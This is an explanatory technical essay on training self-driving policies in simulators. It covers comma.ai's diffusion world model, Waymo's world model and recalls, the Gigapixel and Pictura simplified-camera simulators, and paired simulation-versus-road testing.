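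In HUGSIM, a parked van is a group of Gaussians at a fixed place, so it is still there when the camera turns away and back. A world model has no such list of objects and generates everything from the recent frames and what it has learned about streets in general. It can therefore generate places that no camera recorded, such as the side street in NVIDIA's example of a car that turns right where the recorded one went straight. Other road users can also react to the policy's car without a script, because the network has learned from video how people tend to react. But the method does not guarantee that a van will still be the same van two seconds later.

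### Why comma.ai replaced its redrawing simulator

comma.ai's openpilot steers a customer's car and, on many models, also controls its speed, while the driver watches the road. The company has trained its policies in simulators since 2021. An early one was even simpler than VISTA. It took a recorded frame and warped it as though everything in the picture lay flat on the road, which looks acceptable for small movements and badly distorted for larger ones.

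The policy had to predict the path that the human driver took. The simulator warped the image only when the car was off that path, so the policy learned to work out where the path was from the direction and strength of the distortion, which was much easier than learning where people drive. On a real road the image is never warped, so the policy always behaved as if it were already on the right path and never corrected a mistake. VISTA's redrawn images could in principle have led a policy to learn the same shortcut.

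The engineers solved this by hiding the distortion from the policy. They first trained a vision network on unwarped recordings, with a penalty on the amount of information it passed on, so that it kept the information needed to predict a path and discarded most of the rest. They then froze this network and used the simulator to train only the part that follows it. The new policy could recover both in simulation and on the road. However, according to comma.ai's release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, any improvement to the policy risked bringing the cheating back, which limited what the engineers could change.

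Later versions of the simulator used estimated distances to redraw each frame, as VISTA does. According to *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, wrong distances and filled-in gaps still left visible traces, and reflections and lights looked wrong at night. The simulator also assumed a static scene, so a driver in the next lane did not react if the policy's car swerved towards them. To keep these faults small, comma.ai normally kept the car within 4 m of its recorded position.

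The 4 m range is wider than a lane, which matters for steering, but it allows little variation in speed, because a car driving 2 m/s (7 km/h) slower than the recorded one is 4 m behind it after two seconds. The simulator could therefore rarely show a policy how to speed up or slow down to a sensible speed, and the finished policies did not reliably settle at one on motorways. The images within the permitted range may have been good enough, but the policies were biased because the range left out most of the speed adjustments they had to learn.

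### How the world model generates a frame

Each frame in comma.ai's world model consists of a wide and a narrow view of the road, both 128 by 256 pixels. A separate network compresses the pair from 196,608 numbers to 16,384, and the world model works only with the compressed version. The engineers trained the compressor to restore images with random patches missing, because this made the compressed frames easier to predict.

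The world model itself has 2 billion parameters. It is a diffusion model, which means that it learns to turn random noise into a picture. During training, the program mixes a real compressed frame $x$ with noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_s=(1-s)\,x+s\,\epsilon$$

The mixture ranges from the real frame at $s=0$ to pure noise at $s=1$. The network learns to predict $\epsilon-x$, the difference between the noise and the real frame, using the mixture, the earlier frames and the car's movement. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference in 15 small steps.

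A world model of this kind can easily learn to neglect the action. In ordinary driving, the next frame follows almost completely from the previous ones, so a network can make good predictions while hardly using the information about how the car moves. comma.ai counters this with classifier-free guidance. In its usual form, the network makes one prediction with the condition, $v_a$, and one without it, $v_\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

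$$\hat v=v_\varnothing+w\,(v_a-v_\varnothing)$$

comma.ai uses a strength $w$ of 2, which doubles the effect of the condition. To check the result, the engineers commanded a sideways shift or a change of speed and had another network measure how far the camera seemed to move in the generated video. With guidance, the measured movement followed the command much more closely. A redrawing simulator doesn't need this check, since it calculates the new viewpoint directly.

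The training data consists of 2.5 million minutes of video from customers' cars, or almost five years of driving, and required no human labeling. An earlier version of the dataset covered 77 countries and about 15,000 devices, and was far more varied than the few hours of data used in each VISTA experiment.

Generating video is slow. One GPU produces 12.2 frames a second, and each second of simulated driving takes five frames, so the simulation runs at about 2.4 times real-time speed. Generating a thousand hours of practice would take about 410 GPU-hours. Eight GPUs would need more than two years to generate as much driving as Gigaflow simulates in an hour, though Gigaflow produces no images. *openpilot 0.11* gives no figure for the compute used to train the world model.

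### How the policy learns to recover

Besides the next frame, the world model outputs the path the car should take, which it learns from the paths of human drivers. If it learned only from past frames, it would have the same covariate shift problem as an imitation policy. It would continue from wherever the car was, and the driving policy would learn the same fault.

comma.ai solves this with future anchoring. The world model receives two seconds of real video from before the simulated part and one second from after it. The later second shows where the car has to end up. Both the generated frames and the planned path must lead there, so the plan steers back even after a disturbance. In one demonstration, the engineers pushed the simulated car half a metre to the left and compared world models with and without the anchor.

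Training then goes as follows:

1. The current policy drives in generated video for up to seven seconds. It receives the past two seconds and outputs a path curvature and an acceleration.
2. The program disturbs the car, for example by delaying the steering or changing the effect of the accelerator and brakes.
3. For each position the car gets into, the world model supplies the action that would lead back to the anchor.
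4. The policy learns to choose the same action without access to the anchor.

This closely resembles DAgger, except that the expert is a neural network with a privileged observation of the future.

The disturbances in the second step vary how the car responds to its steering, which is a form of domain randomisation. A particular car's response has to come from outside the video network, because the action that the world model receives is a change in the camera's position and angle. *openpilot 0.10.3* describes a small change to the disturbances, which now had to start from zero. The redrawing simulator could begin with the car already off course.

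Anchoring also restricts what can happen in the simulation. If a traffic light is green in the final second of the recording, the generated light turns green on time. If the human driver stopped behind a lorry, the anchor shows the car standing safely behind it, which biases the generated video towards that ending even when the policy brakes late. The policy still learns to brake because it copies the plan, but it probably gets little practice in situations where somebody has already braked too late.

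A plan based on the future can also respond to something not yet visible, such as a pedestrian behind a van who later made the human driver brake. The policy cannot copy such a plan reliably because it cannot tell this street from one with no pedestrian behind the van.

### From generated video to customers' cars

comma.ai's imitation-only policy had failed its closed-loop tests, and both simulators provided the practice it lacked. The world model's advantage lay less in lane keeping, which redrawn images already taught quite well, than in its wider range of movement.

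comma.ai brought the world model into use in stages. In 2025, *openpilot 0.10* introduced a policy that learned from the world model's plans but still saw redrawn images. The engineers passed those images through the compressor during training, so that they could test the loss of detail separately from any invented content. They found that it made no noticeable difference to the policy. Version 0.11 followed in March 2026 with a policy trained entirely on generated video. comma.ai believes it is the first robotic system sold to real users that learned wholly in a learned simulator.

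To check whether retraining had fixed the motorway problem, the engineers started simulated drives on an empty motorway at different speeds. The new policy settled at an appropriate speed much more firmly than earlier ones. This improvement suggests that the old simulator's limited range had caused the problem. Because the test was simulated, it doesn't show how large the improvement is on a real motorway.

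Users' choices provide evidence of how well the learned policy drives on real roads. openpilot has a "Chill" mode, in which a conventional rule keeps the distance to the car in front, and an "Experimental" mode, in which the learned policy controls the speed. Users of the pre-release software now prefer Experimental mode, which suggests that the policy drives comfortably and chooses speeds well. However, drivers who install pre-release software are unusual, and their preference doesn't measure safety.

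The company's website, *make driving chill*, reports more than 30,000 cars and 414.6 million miles driven. The mileage can't be used as a safety record for the new policy because it includes years of driving with older policies.

In September 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of openpilot over five crashes. Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026) reports that the cars hit stopped vehicles, and that three people were killed and 11 others injured. The investigation is preliminary, and 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out that a device that was switched on was not necessarily controlling the car.

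Several facts make it hard to connect these crashes with a simulator. At least one fatal crash may have involved a modified version of the software. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), it apparently happened in February, a month before version 0.11 came out. Openpilot is also designed to limit how hard it brakes, and on some cars the manufacturer's own cruise control does the braking. In Chill mode, the car depends on a conventional rule and on a detector for the vehicle ahead. *openpilot 0.10* reports that a filter had excluded 78% of low-speed frames from the detector's training, which the engineers reduced to 52%. They then checked the detector in 25 CARLA scenarios with a stopped car. A failure to brake for a stopped vehicle could therefore come from faulty data selection even if the simulated images were sound.

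### The Waymo World Model

Waymo uses generated worlds mainly to reach situations that its cars rarely or never encounter. Waymo (2026) announced its own world model in February, adapted from Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. NeurIPS's *Genie 3* reports that the original model runs at 24 frames a second in 720p and that its worlds stay consistent for minutes.

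Most driving simulators of this kind learn only from their developer's own recordings. Genie 3's training videos also show things such as tornadoes and elephants. Waymo wanted to use that knowledge, so it trained Genie 3 further to generate lidar points as well as camera images. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so the model has to extrapolate an elephant's lidar signal from the animals and objects that Waymo's sensors have recorded. Waymo did not report in its announcement how well the model reproduces multiple echoes and motion blur, two of the lidar effects that mattered most to Manivasagam and colleagues' driving system.

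Engineers can change the car's own movement and the layout of the scene, including traffic lights and other road users. They can also use a written description to change the weather, time of day and content. The model can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with all of Waymo's sensors.

Engineers can use a world model to replay a real event with a different decision. If a Waymo car gave way, they can ask whether it could safely have gone first. The answer depends on how the generated driver reacts, so a world model whose drivers give way too readily would make going first look safer than it is. Cooperative traffic causes the same problem in kinematic simulators, but the problem is harder to inspect in a world model because no formula determines when a generated driver brakes.

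Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that closed-loop simulation also makes reinforcement learning possible. A separate AI system, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving in real and simulated trips. It covers millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. At 30 mph, ten billion miles would take a real-time video generator about 38,000 years, or about 38,000 copies of it one year. Generated video seems unlikely to account for most of the simulated miles.

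Waymo's announcement supports its claims about the model with videos. It reports no measurements of image quality, of how closely the video follows the chosen action, or of how well simulated results predict real ones. Waymo also gives only examples to support its claim that the model stays realistic far from the recorded route, where Gaussian splatting breaks down. An efficient version runs in real time and can simulate longer scenes with what Waymo calls a dramatic reduction in computing, but the post gives no figure for the reduction.

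| | comma.ai, version 0.11 | Waymo World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Generated sensors | two camera views | cameras and lidar |
| Speed | 12.2 frames a second per GPU | real time for the efficient version |
| Driving data | 2.5 million minutes | no figure given |
| Manual labels for the simulator | none | no figure given |
| Evidence that the video follows the action | commanded and measured movement compared | example videos |
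| Use of the policies | drivers must supervise | driverless |

### Where generated video can mislead a policy

Generated video can look right even when an object disappears or appears from nowhere. Suppose a pedestrian walked behind a van three seconds before the simulated part begins. comma.ai's world model receives only the last two seconds, which don't show the pedestrian, so the network may leave the street empty unless the anchor shows the pedestrian. If a hazard vanishes, the policy learns that it had no need to slow down. It can also learn to brake unnecessarily if the network invents a hazard.

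Measures of image quality may not detect when a small but important object is missing. comma.ai uses LPIPS, which compares features that a recognition network extracts from a generated and a real image, and found that quality improves with more data and a larger world model. But in an image of comma.ai's size, from a camera with a 60-degree view, a pedestrian 50 m away would cover only about 17 of the 32,768 pixels. The pedestrian could vanish with almost no effect on the average score, even though a car at motorway speed needs that distance to stop.

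A simulator that responds too weakly to the chosen action causes a different error. If the steering should move the car 1 m but the video shows it moving only 80 cm, a policy trained by reinforcement learning may learn to steer a quarter more than necessary and then overcorrect on the road. comma.ai's policy is less exposed to this error because it learns by copying planned actions instead of maximizing a reward, but an inaccurate response can still put it in the wrong situations during training.

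The sim-to-real gap is hardest to close for dangerous driving. Recordings of cars entering a bend much too fast or failing to brake at a junction are rare, and nobody can safely collect thousands of them. A world model trained on normal driving may therefore continue a dangerous action with a normal outcome, for example by moving the other car out of the way just in time, which makes the policy look safer than it is. *ReSim* (2025) adds dangerous driving from a conventional simulator to the real recordings. The world model then learns what reckless actions can lead to, but it may also learn any mistakes in the conventional simulator's crashes.

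Collisions are also harder to detect in generated video, because it contains no bounding boxes to check for overlap. Developers have to supply positions separately or train another network to score the video, as *ReSim* does with a reward learned from simulation. The policy can then learn to exploit that network's errors as well as the simulator's. comma.ai trains its policy to copy a plan, so it needs no collision check.

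comma.ai expects less cheating in a learned simulator. Its engineers argue that a policy won't exploit the simulator as long as the policy is the smaller of the two networks. The argument is plausible for faults that take a lot of computation to detect. It is less convincing for simple ones, because a small network can pick up a regular blur or flicker as easily as it once picked up the warping. One possible check would be to train a small network to guess from single generated frames how far the car has strayed from the recorded path, and then see whether it can do the same with real images taken from different positions in the lane.

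There are no general standards for such checks yet. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no current benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use. EVMagz reports that the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve are studying whether models such as Wayve's GAIA-3 can support formal safety evaluations. Wayve says that GAIA-3's results match real driving more closely in early internal tests, but EVMagz gives no figures.

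### What Waymo's recalls say about its simulator

Waymo's February announcement includes a video of a suburban cul-de-sac under standing flood water, with furniture floating in it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a real road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles.

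The ability to generate a flood did not prevent the failure, but the failure does not show that the generated floods were unrealistic. The car detected the water but chose the wrong response. Waymo may never have trained or tested this software on floods in the world model, or may have done so only on slow streets, whereas the recall concerns faster roads. Or the simulated car may have driven through the water unharmed, which would have made slowing down look sufficient.

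Flooded roads show a limit of learning from video. NeurIPS describes Genie 3 as able to model water, but muddy water can look much the same whether it is ankle-deep or waist-deep, and a driver needs to know which it is. A world model can generate a convincing flood and still have no reliable basis for predicting whether the car will get through, especially if drivers who turn back leave no video of the crossing.

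On the day of the event, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. This first remedy did not rely on better training. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that the final remedy was still under development and asked for an amended report.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers a recall of 3,871 vehicles over construction zones on motorways. In six events in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars drove past signs closing a slip road and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

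These causes would point to different faults in training. If the software recognised simulated cones but missed real ones, the simulated sensor data might be at fault. If it recognised the zone but entered it to avoid something else, the priorities built into the reward or the planner would be a likelier cause, and more realistic cones would not have helped. The filing uses "and/or", so it is unclear how many events had each cause. Waymo's update changed recognition and priorities, and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. All its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

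Neither recall report mentions a simulator. The number of recalled vehicles doesn't measure a simulator's quality either, since it counts every car with the affected software, and most of them may never have encountered a flood or driven into a closed lane. Recalls also cover only the failures that remained, so they would not show any mistakes that practice in generated worlds had prevented.

Waymo could learn more by recreating each event in its world model and running the software version that was in the car. If the simulated car also drove between the cones, the simulator could have revealed the problem in advance, but Waymo lacked the right scenario or a rule to mark the behaviour as a failure. If the simulated car stayed out of the closed lane every time, the simulation must differ from the road in some important way. To find the difference, the engineers could replace the generated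 camera images, lidar points and traffic with the recorded ones, one at a time, until the simulated car made the same mistake.

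## Gigapixel and Pictura: simplified camera images at kinematic speed

comma.ai's world model generates about 12 frames a second on one graphics processor. In the same second, a fast kinematic simulator computes hundreds of thousands of agent steps, but it gives the policy lists of numbers instead of images. Gigapixel and Pictura, two systems from 2026, add camera views to a kinematic simulator without trying to make them realistic. Cars are coloured boxes and lane markings are thin lines. Both systems test whether a policy needs realistic images while it learns to drive, or only afterwards, when it learns to recognise a real street.

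### What the cameras show

Both systems extend PufferDrive, the simulator the Tartu researchers also used. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes Gigapixel, which draws road users and obstacles as blue boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. It has no buildings, so the simulated camera can see around corners that are blind on the real street.

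*Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a somewhat richer world, built mainly at the French research laboratory valeo.ai. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians have different colours, and each side of a box has its own shade, so a policy can detect which way a car is facing. A traffic light is visible only from the approach it controls, and walls hide what is behind them.

These images leave out textures, shadows and weather but preserve perspective, so a distant car covers only a few pixels and nearer objects hide farther ones. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Gigapixel can't represent debris or unusual obstacles, so a policy trained in it can't learn to steer around a ladder in the road.

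### Gigapixel's teacher and student

Reinforcement learning needs billions of steps, and with a large camera network every step requires a lot of computation. Rowe and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning only for a small teacher policy, then use that teacher to train the camera policy.

The teacher closely follows Gigaflow's design. It has 2.7 million parameters, receives privileged observations, and learned by self-play for 25 billion agent steps. Its training scenes came from 335,000 nuPlan recordings of 20 seconds each. The teacher drove all the vehicles, while pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights followed their recorded behavior. Training took 24 hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors.

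The student is DrivoR, an existing network that turns camera images into a planned path. It learns through DAgger, the method in which an expert corrects a policy in the situations the policy gets itself into. Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on video games, including a racing game in which the policy had to steer a car. For a student with settings $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{S\sim d(\pi_\theta)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(O_{\text{cam}}(S)),\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(O_{\text{priv}}(S))\big)\Big]$$

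Here, $S$ is the full state of the simulated world, $O_{\text{cam}}(S)$ is what the student's cameras show, $O_{\text{priv}}(S)$ is the teacher's privileged observation, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the student's and teacher's outputs. The objective averages over $d(\pi_\theta)$, the distribution of states that the student's own driving leads to, whereas ordinary imitation averages over the states that the expert's driving leads to.

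In Gigapixel, the student drives every car in the scene using that car's cameras. To produce the training targets for a given moment, the program copies the simulated world and lets the teacher drive all the cars in the copy for four seconds. Each car's path becomes the target for the student in that car. The program discards targets in which the teacher crashed or left the road, and gives turns five times the weight of straight driving, which is far more common.

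A beginner would crash all the time, so the teacher helps with the driving at first. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes DAgger's driver as a mixture:

$$\pi_t=\beta_t\,\pi^{*}+(1-\beta_t)\,\hat\pi_t$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is the expert, $\hat\pi_t$ is the current student and $\beta_t$ is the probability that the expert acts. Rowe and colleagues lower $\beta_t$ steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 125 million steps, and the student drives alone for the last 25 million. Unlike the original method, Gigapixel keeps at most 25,000 examples at a time. Training the student took 36 hours on the same number of H200s.

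In a test with a small camera network, DAgger reached a set driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning. That figure excludes the teacher's 25 billion steps, but training the teacher took less computing time than training the student.

### Adapting only the perception

After this training, the student can drive from images of blue boxes but has not yet driven from photographs. Rowe and colleagues take about 100,000 moments from real drives (85,000 for the NAVSIM tests) and use Gigapixel to draw each one from its recorded boxes, map and traffic lights. Each drawn image is paired with a real one that shows the same scene from the same position.

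They then make two copies of the student. One receives the drawn image and stays fixed. The other receives the real image and learns to produce the same plan and the same internal features $E$:

$$\min\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}+\lambda\left\|E_{\text{real}}-E_{\text{drawn}}\right\|^{2}$$

Adaptation changes only the perception part of the second copy. The planning part stays frozen, so what it learned about following, merging and recovering should still work if the features match. Adaptation takes about 12 hours on four A100s. It needs three-dimensional boxes and a map for every image, but no record of how a human drove.

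As in the van experiment with CARLA, part of the student's ability to recognise a road comes from real photographs. The student starts from DINOv2, an image network already trained on a huge collection of them, so it has some knowledge of what the real world looks like before it learns to drive among blue boxes.

### Results on HUGSIM and NAVSIM

Rowe and colleagues compared policies with the same network but different training. The "simple" version outputs a single path, while the full version proposes 64 and picks the one with the highest predicted score. SimScale is a set of simulated recovery manoeuvres added to the human data. All scores are out of 100.

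| Policy | HUGSIM | NAVSIM, second version | From recorded positions | From shifted positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, human driving | 35.7 | 48.3 | 80.9 | 59.4 |
| Full, human driving and SimScale | 38.1 | 54.7 | 84.2 | 64.6 |
| Full, Gigapixel | 38.5 | 50.1 | 77.8 | 63.5 |
| Simple, human driving | 20.7 | 25.5 | 65.2 | 38.4 |
| Simple, Gigapixel | 33.2 | 29.5 | 60.9 | 45.5 |

Gigapixel's lead of 0.4 points over the strongest baseline on HUGSIM is too small to mean much. *Argus* reports that when the final training stage of a later camera policy was repeated with three random seeds, the HUGSIM scores had a standard deviation of 0.6. The simple planner's gain of 12.5 points is much better evidence. It also better isolates the effect of the training, because the full version chooses between paths using a component trained separately to predict a NAVSIM score.

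On NAVSIM, the Gigapixel policies did worse than their human-trained counterparts from the recorded positions and better from the shifted ones. VISTA's results showed a similar pattern, but Gigapixel's policies learned to recover by training on images that looked nothing like a street.

In HUGSIM's hardest scenarios, where other cars attack, Gigapixel's full policy scored lower than the policy trained on human driving (21.6 compared with 32.5). Rowe and colleagues watched examples and found that the human-trained policy tends to drive fast enough to escape its attackers, while theirs gives way and gets stuck. Over the whole benchmark, however, the human-trained policy's average collision speed was 5.27 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for Gigapixel's. A car has about seven times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed, so this difference would matter on a road, but the score doesn't reflect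 it.

Rowe and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the simple planner on HUGSIM again:

- With the student driving only one car per scene, the score fell from 33.2 to 30.1.
- A student that copied the teacher without ever driving itself scored 18.6.
- Without the matching of internal features, the score was 18.5, and it fell to 15.8 when the planning part could change as well.

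Training the student on its own mistakes and matching the features therefore each improved the result by about 15 points, and filling the scene with copies of the student improved it by about three.

In Gigapixel's own test scenes, the student that only copied the teacher stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while the one trained with self-play and DAgger kept improving with more training. These tests used drawn images and replayed traffic, and Rowe and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra training also raised scores on real images.

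### Decisions that the student cannot justify

Yin and colleagues object to using a privileged teacher, arguing that a student that copies one learns decisions that its own observations don't support.

Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van in 5% of cases. The teacher brakes in those cases and drives on in the other 95%, but the student's images are identical in all of them. Gigapixel's simple planner learns by minimising absolute error, so its best single prediction is the median, which is not to brake. With squared error, it would brake about 5% as hard as the teacher. Either way, the student doesn't learn to pass the van slowly as a precaution, because the teacher never does. Rowe and colleagues list this mismatch in the information available to the teacher and the student among the limitations of their method.

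Pictura trains its policy, Alberti, entirely by reinforcement learning on the drawn camera views, without a teacher. Yin and colleagues compared Alberti with a privileged policy trained in the same way. In 16 scenes, they deleted one nearby road user at a time, 88,000 times in all, and measured how much each policy's probability of braking changed. The privileged policy reacted even when the deleted road user had been completely hidden. Alberti could not, because deleting a hidden road user leaves the images unchanged.

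The driving tests at blind corners are more informative. Yin and colleagues picked hundreds of moments when a car was approaching a corner that hid another vehicle, and let each policy take over from the same position. Alberti approached more slowly than the privileged policy, so it was further from the other vehicle when it came into view. Both policies then slowed at similar rates, so Alberti's safety margin came from its slower approach. At similar corners with no vehicle behind them, the privileged policy sped up, while Alberti was just as careful as before. The reward has no term for blind corners, and Alberti learned this caution because it could hit things that the walls had hidden from it.

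### How well Alberti drives

Alberti trained in eight CARLA towns for 50 billion agent steps, or about 35 million km, roughly 2% of Gigaflow's distance. Each road user has four 96-by-54-pixel cameras. The policy receives only the current images, so it can't directly measure how fast another car is moving.

The table compares it with two privileged policies that had the same amount of training. The reduced policy doesn't receive other cars' speeds or its own position and angle within the lane, but it still receives the positions of hidden cars. In each test, every car runs a copy of the same policy. The Waymo rows use road layouts, starting points and destinations from Waymo recordings that none of the policies had trained on.

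| Test | Privileged | Privileged, reduced | Alberti |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA towns: caused a collision | 4.3% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| CARLA towns: left the road | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| CARLA towns: ran a red light | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| CARLA towns: km per infraction | 33.5 | 27.0 | 11.6 |
| Waymo layouts: caused a collision | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Waymo layouts: left the road | 6.7% | 14.3% | 1.4% |
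| Waymo layouts: reached the destination | 72% | 59% | 86% |

In the CARLA towns, Alberti stayed on the road about as well as the privileged policies but ran red lights six times as often. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because the lights are too small in its images. With a 60-degree camera of this resolution, an object 1 m wide covers less than two pixels at 50 m. The privileged policies receive the light's colour as a number at any distance.

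The order reversed on the Waymo layouts, which have no traffic lights. Yin and colleagues explain that Pictura draws both kinds of map in the same style, so Alberti's images hardly change, while the privileged policies receive raw measurements that differ between the two. For example, the CARLA maps store a road edge in pieces of at most 10 m, while Waymo's pieces can be about 100 m long. For the privileged policies, the researchers cut these into 5 m pieces, the length that worked best, but those policies still left the road far more often than Alberti.

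This looks like a policy bias towards the simulator's data format. Privileged observations don't necessarily cause it, since Gigaflow's policy also received them and rarely left the road in Waymax. The test shows zero-shot transfer to real street plans, but the images still showed only coloured boxes.

Alberti's training also qualifies Rowe and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning from images takes too much compute. Rowe and colleagues were considering large networks such as DrivoR, which has about 41 million parameters, whereas Alberti's network is small and takes tiny images as input.

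### Comparing the speeds

Gigapixel runs at about 50,000 agent steps a second on one processor, and Pictura runs at up to 500,000, according to their developers. The tenfold difference is misleading because the speeds were measured on different hardware and under different conditions.

| System | Hardware | Activity | Agent steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigapixel | one A100L | developers' headline figure | about 50,000 |
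| Gigapixel | eight H200s | training the student | about 1,200 |
| Pictura | one H100 | drawing images only | up to 500,000 |
| Pictura | 32 H100s | training Alberti, peak | about 1.3 million |

On the same A100L and at the same image sizes, Yin and colleagues found that Pictura drew images at 1.4 to 4.1 times Gigapixel's published speeds. The gap is wider on the newer H100 because Pictura draws with the processor's general-purpose cores, which are faster on that chip. Gigapixel's drawing software, Madrona, relies on dedicated graphics circuits, which chip makers have cut back on processors meant for AI. When Yin and colleagues rebuilt Pictura's drawing step in Madrona, the rebuilt version ran more slowly on the H100 than on the older A100L.

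In Rowe and colleagues' own comparison, Gigapixel's faster rendering method was about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM at 512 by 512 pixels on an A100L. They report this as a ratio, and it covers only rendering.

Drawing speed is a poor guide to training time. Gigapixel's student trained for 150 million steps in 36 hours, which works out to about 1,200 steps a second, or 150 per processor. Alberti's training reached about 41,000 steps a second per processor. The student has a much larger network and 5 to 21 times as many pixels per camera, and the teacher has to drive for four seconds to produce each target. Alberti itself trained several times more slowly per processor than the smaller Tartu policy, which used no images and ran on a newer chip. At its peak speed, Alberti's full training would take about 11 hours on the 32 H100s, or 340 GPU-hours.

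### From drawn images to realistic ones

Nobody has adapted Alberti to real images. In October, *TerraTransfer++* (2026), from another team, noted that Pictura's policies still needed a further training stage to adapt them to real images. In November, Pictura's developers presented Argus, a new policy that has completed such a stage.

Argus first learned to drive from drawn images, in 60 billion steps of self-play that took 2,100 GPU-hours on A100s. A shorter stage among replayed traffic followed. The developers then replaced the image-processing part of the model. As in Gigapixel's last stage, the new part was trained on pairs of drawn and realistic images to produce the same internal signals as the old one, while the driving part stayed frozen. The realistic images came from AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes and covered 25 hours of driving.

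To test the objection to privileged training, the developers put a privileged policy through the same process. Before the switch to camera images, the two policies drove about equally well in AlpaSim. The privileged one scored 90.9 and the one trained on drawn images scored 88.8. After the switch, the privileged policy kept 66% of its score and the other kept 95%. On HUGSIM, they kept 75% and 97%. These results strongly support Pictura's approach, but they don't test Gigapixel's, whose student practises with drawn images before it receives real ones.

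Argus also scored 54.1 on the HUGSIM scenarios where Gigapixel scored 38.5. That comparison is less fair, because Argus receives three points on its route, up to 120 m ahead, while Gigapixel's policy receives only a command to go left, right or straight on.

Argus left the road in 23 of 441 AlpaSim scenes when driving from camera images, compared with 3 when the same driving part received drawn images. It tended to leave the road where the recorded car had passed close to the kerb, and in one case there was snow. Drawn images never show an unclear kerb, because they take it from the map as a clean line, so the policy had never needed to keep further from an edge it couldn't make out.

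Some of Argus's high score also comes from adapting to AlpaSim's traffic. After self-play alone, replayed cars hit the policy from behind in 147 of the 441 scenes. Training among replayed traffic cut this to 13 and raised the score from 61.1 to 89.3, while the average speed increased by more than a third. Part of the increase is reasonable, because the recordings include motorways and the self-play maps did not allow such speeds. But a policy that has learned to keep ahead of cars that never brake for it may drive too fast around human drivers. Argus's HUGSIM score fell by 4.5 points after the same training stage.

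None of these policies has driven a real vehicle. NAVSIM tested Gigapixel's policy on real photographs, but only for single plans, and HUGSIM's closed-loop images are reconstructions. Argus was both trained and tested on reconstructed images, and its developers write that evaluation on data from deployed cameras "remains open".

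## The same tests run in simulation and on physical vehicles

Scores like those of Gigapixel, Alberti and Argus are useful only if they predict what a real car will do, which a paired test can check. Engineers run the same driving system through matching scenarios in simulation and in a physical vehicle, then compare the results. The road layout, obstacles, starting speed and definition of a failure must all match, or a difference in the results could come from the test set-up instead of the simulator. VISTA's road trials came close to a paired test but counted failures differently in simulation and on the road, and Waabi's paired lidar study compared plans without driving a car.

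### Comparing the verdicts

Suppose engineers run 200 scenarios both ways and get these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 175 | 10 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 5 |

The system fails 15 times in simulation and 15 times on the road, so its success rate is 92.5% in both. If success rate is the measure of performance, the gap $G$ is zero. But the simulation result is wrong in 20 scenarios. The system passes in simulation but fails on the road in ten of them (false confidence), and fails only in simulation in the other ten (false alarms).

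The simulated and physical tests give the same verdict in 90% of the scenarios, but agreement is a poor measure of a simulator when failures are rare. A simulator that passed every scenario would match the physical results in 185 of the 200, or 92.5%, without detecting a single failure.

The rate of false confidence also depends on the denominator. Of the 185 scenarios that passed in simulation, 10 failed on the road, or about 5%. But the simulation missed 10 of the 15 real failures, or 67%. The first figure is useful for deciding whether to trust a pass, and the second for estimating how many dangerous faults the simulator will miss. The simulator still has some predictive value, because a scenario that fails in simulation is about six times as likely to fail on the road as one that passes.

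In their survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues ask researchers to publish the full table of passes and failures and to separate routine scenarios from borderline ones. Borderline scenarios need repeated runs. If a car hits an obstacle in half of its attempts, a perfect simulator would reproduce that rate, but one simulated run and one real run would still disagree half the time.

### One small car, four kinds of test

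Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, went further than a simple pair. They ran the same scenarios in four ways, replacing more of the simulation with real equipment each time:

- In pure simulation, the car, the track and the sensors are all virtual.
- In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on a real floor, but the driving system receives simulated sensor data for the car's current position.
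- In mixed reality, the real car uses its real sensors, and a program draws virtual obstacles into their data.
- In the physical test, everything is real, including the obstacles.

If a failure disappears between the first and second kinds of test, the simulated motion is the likely cause. If it disappears between the second and third, the simulated sensor data is the likely cause.

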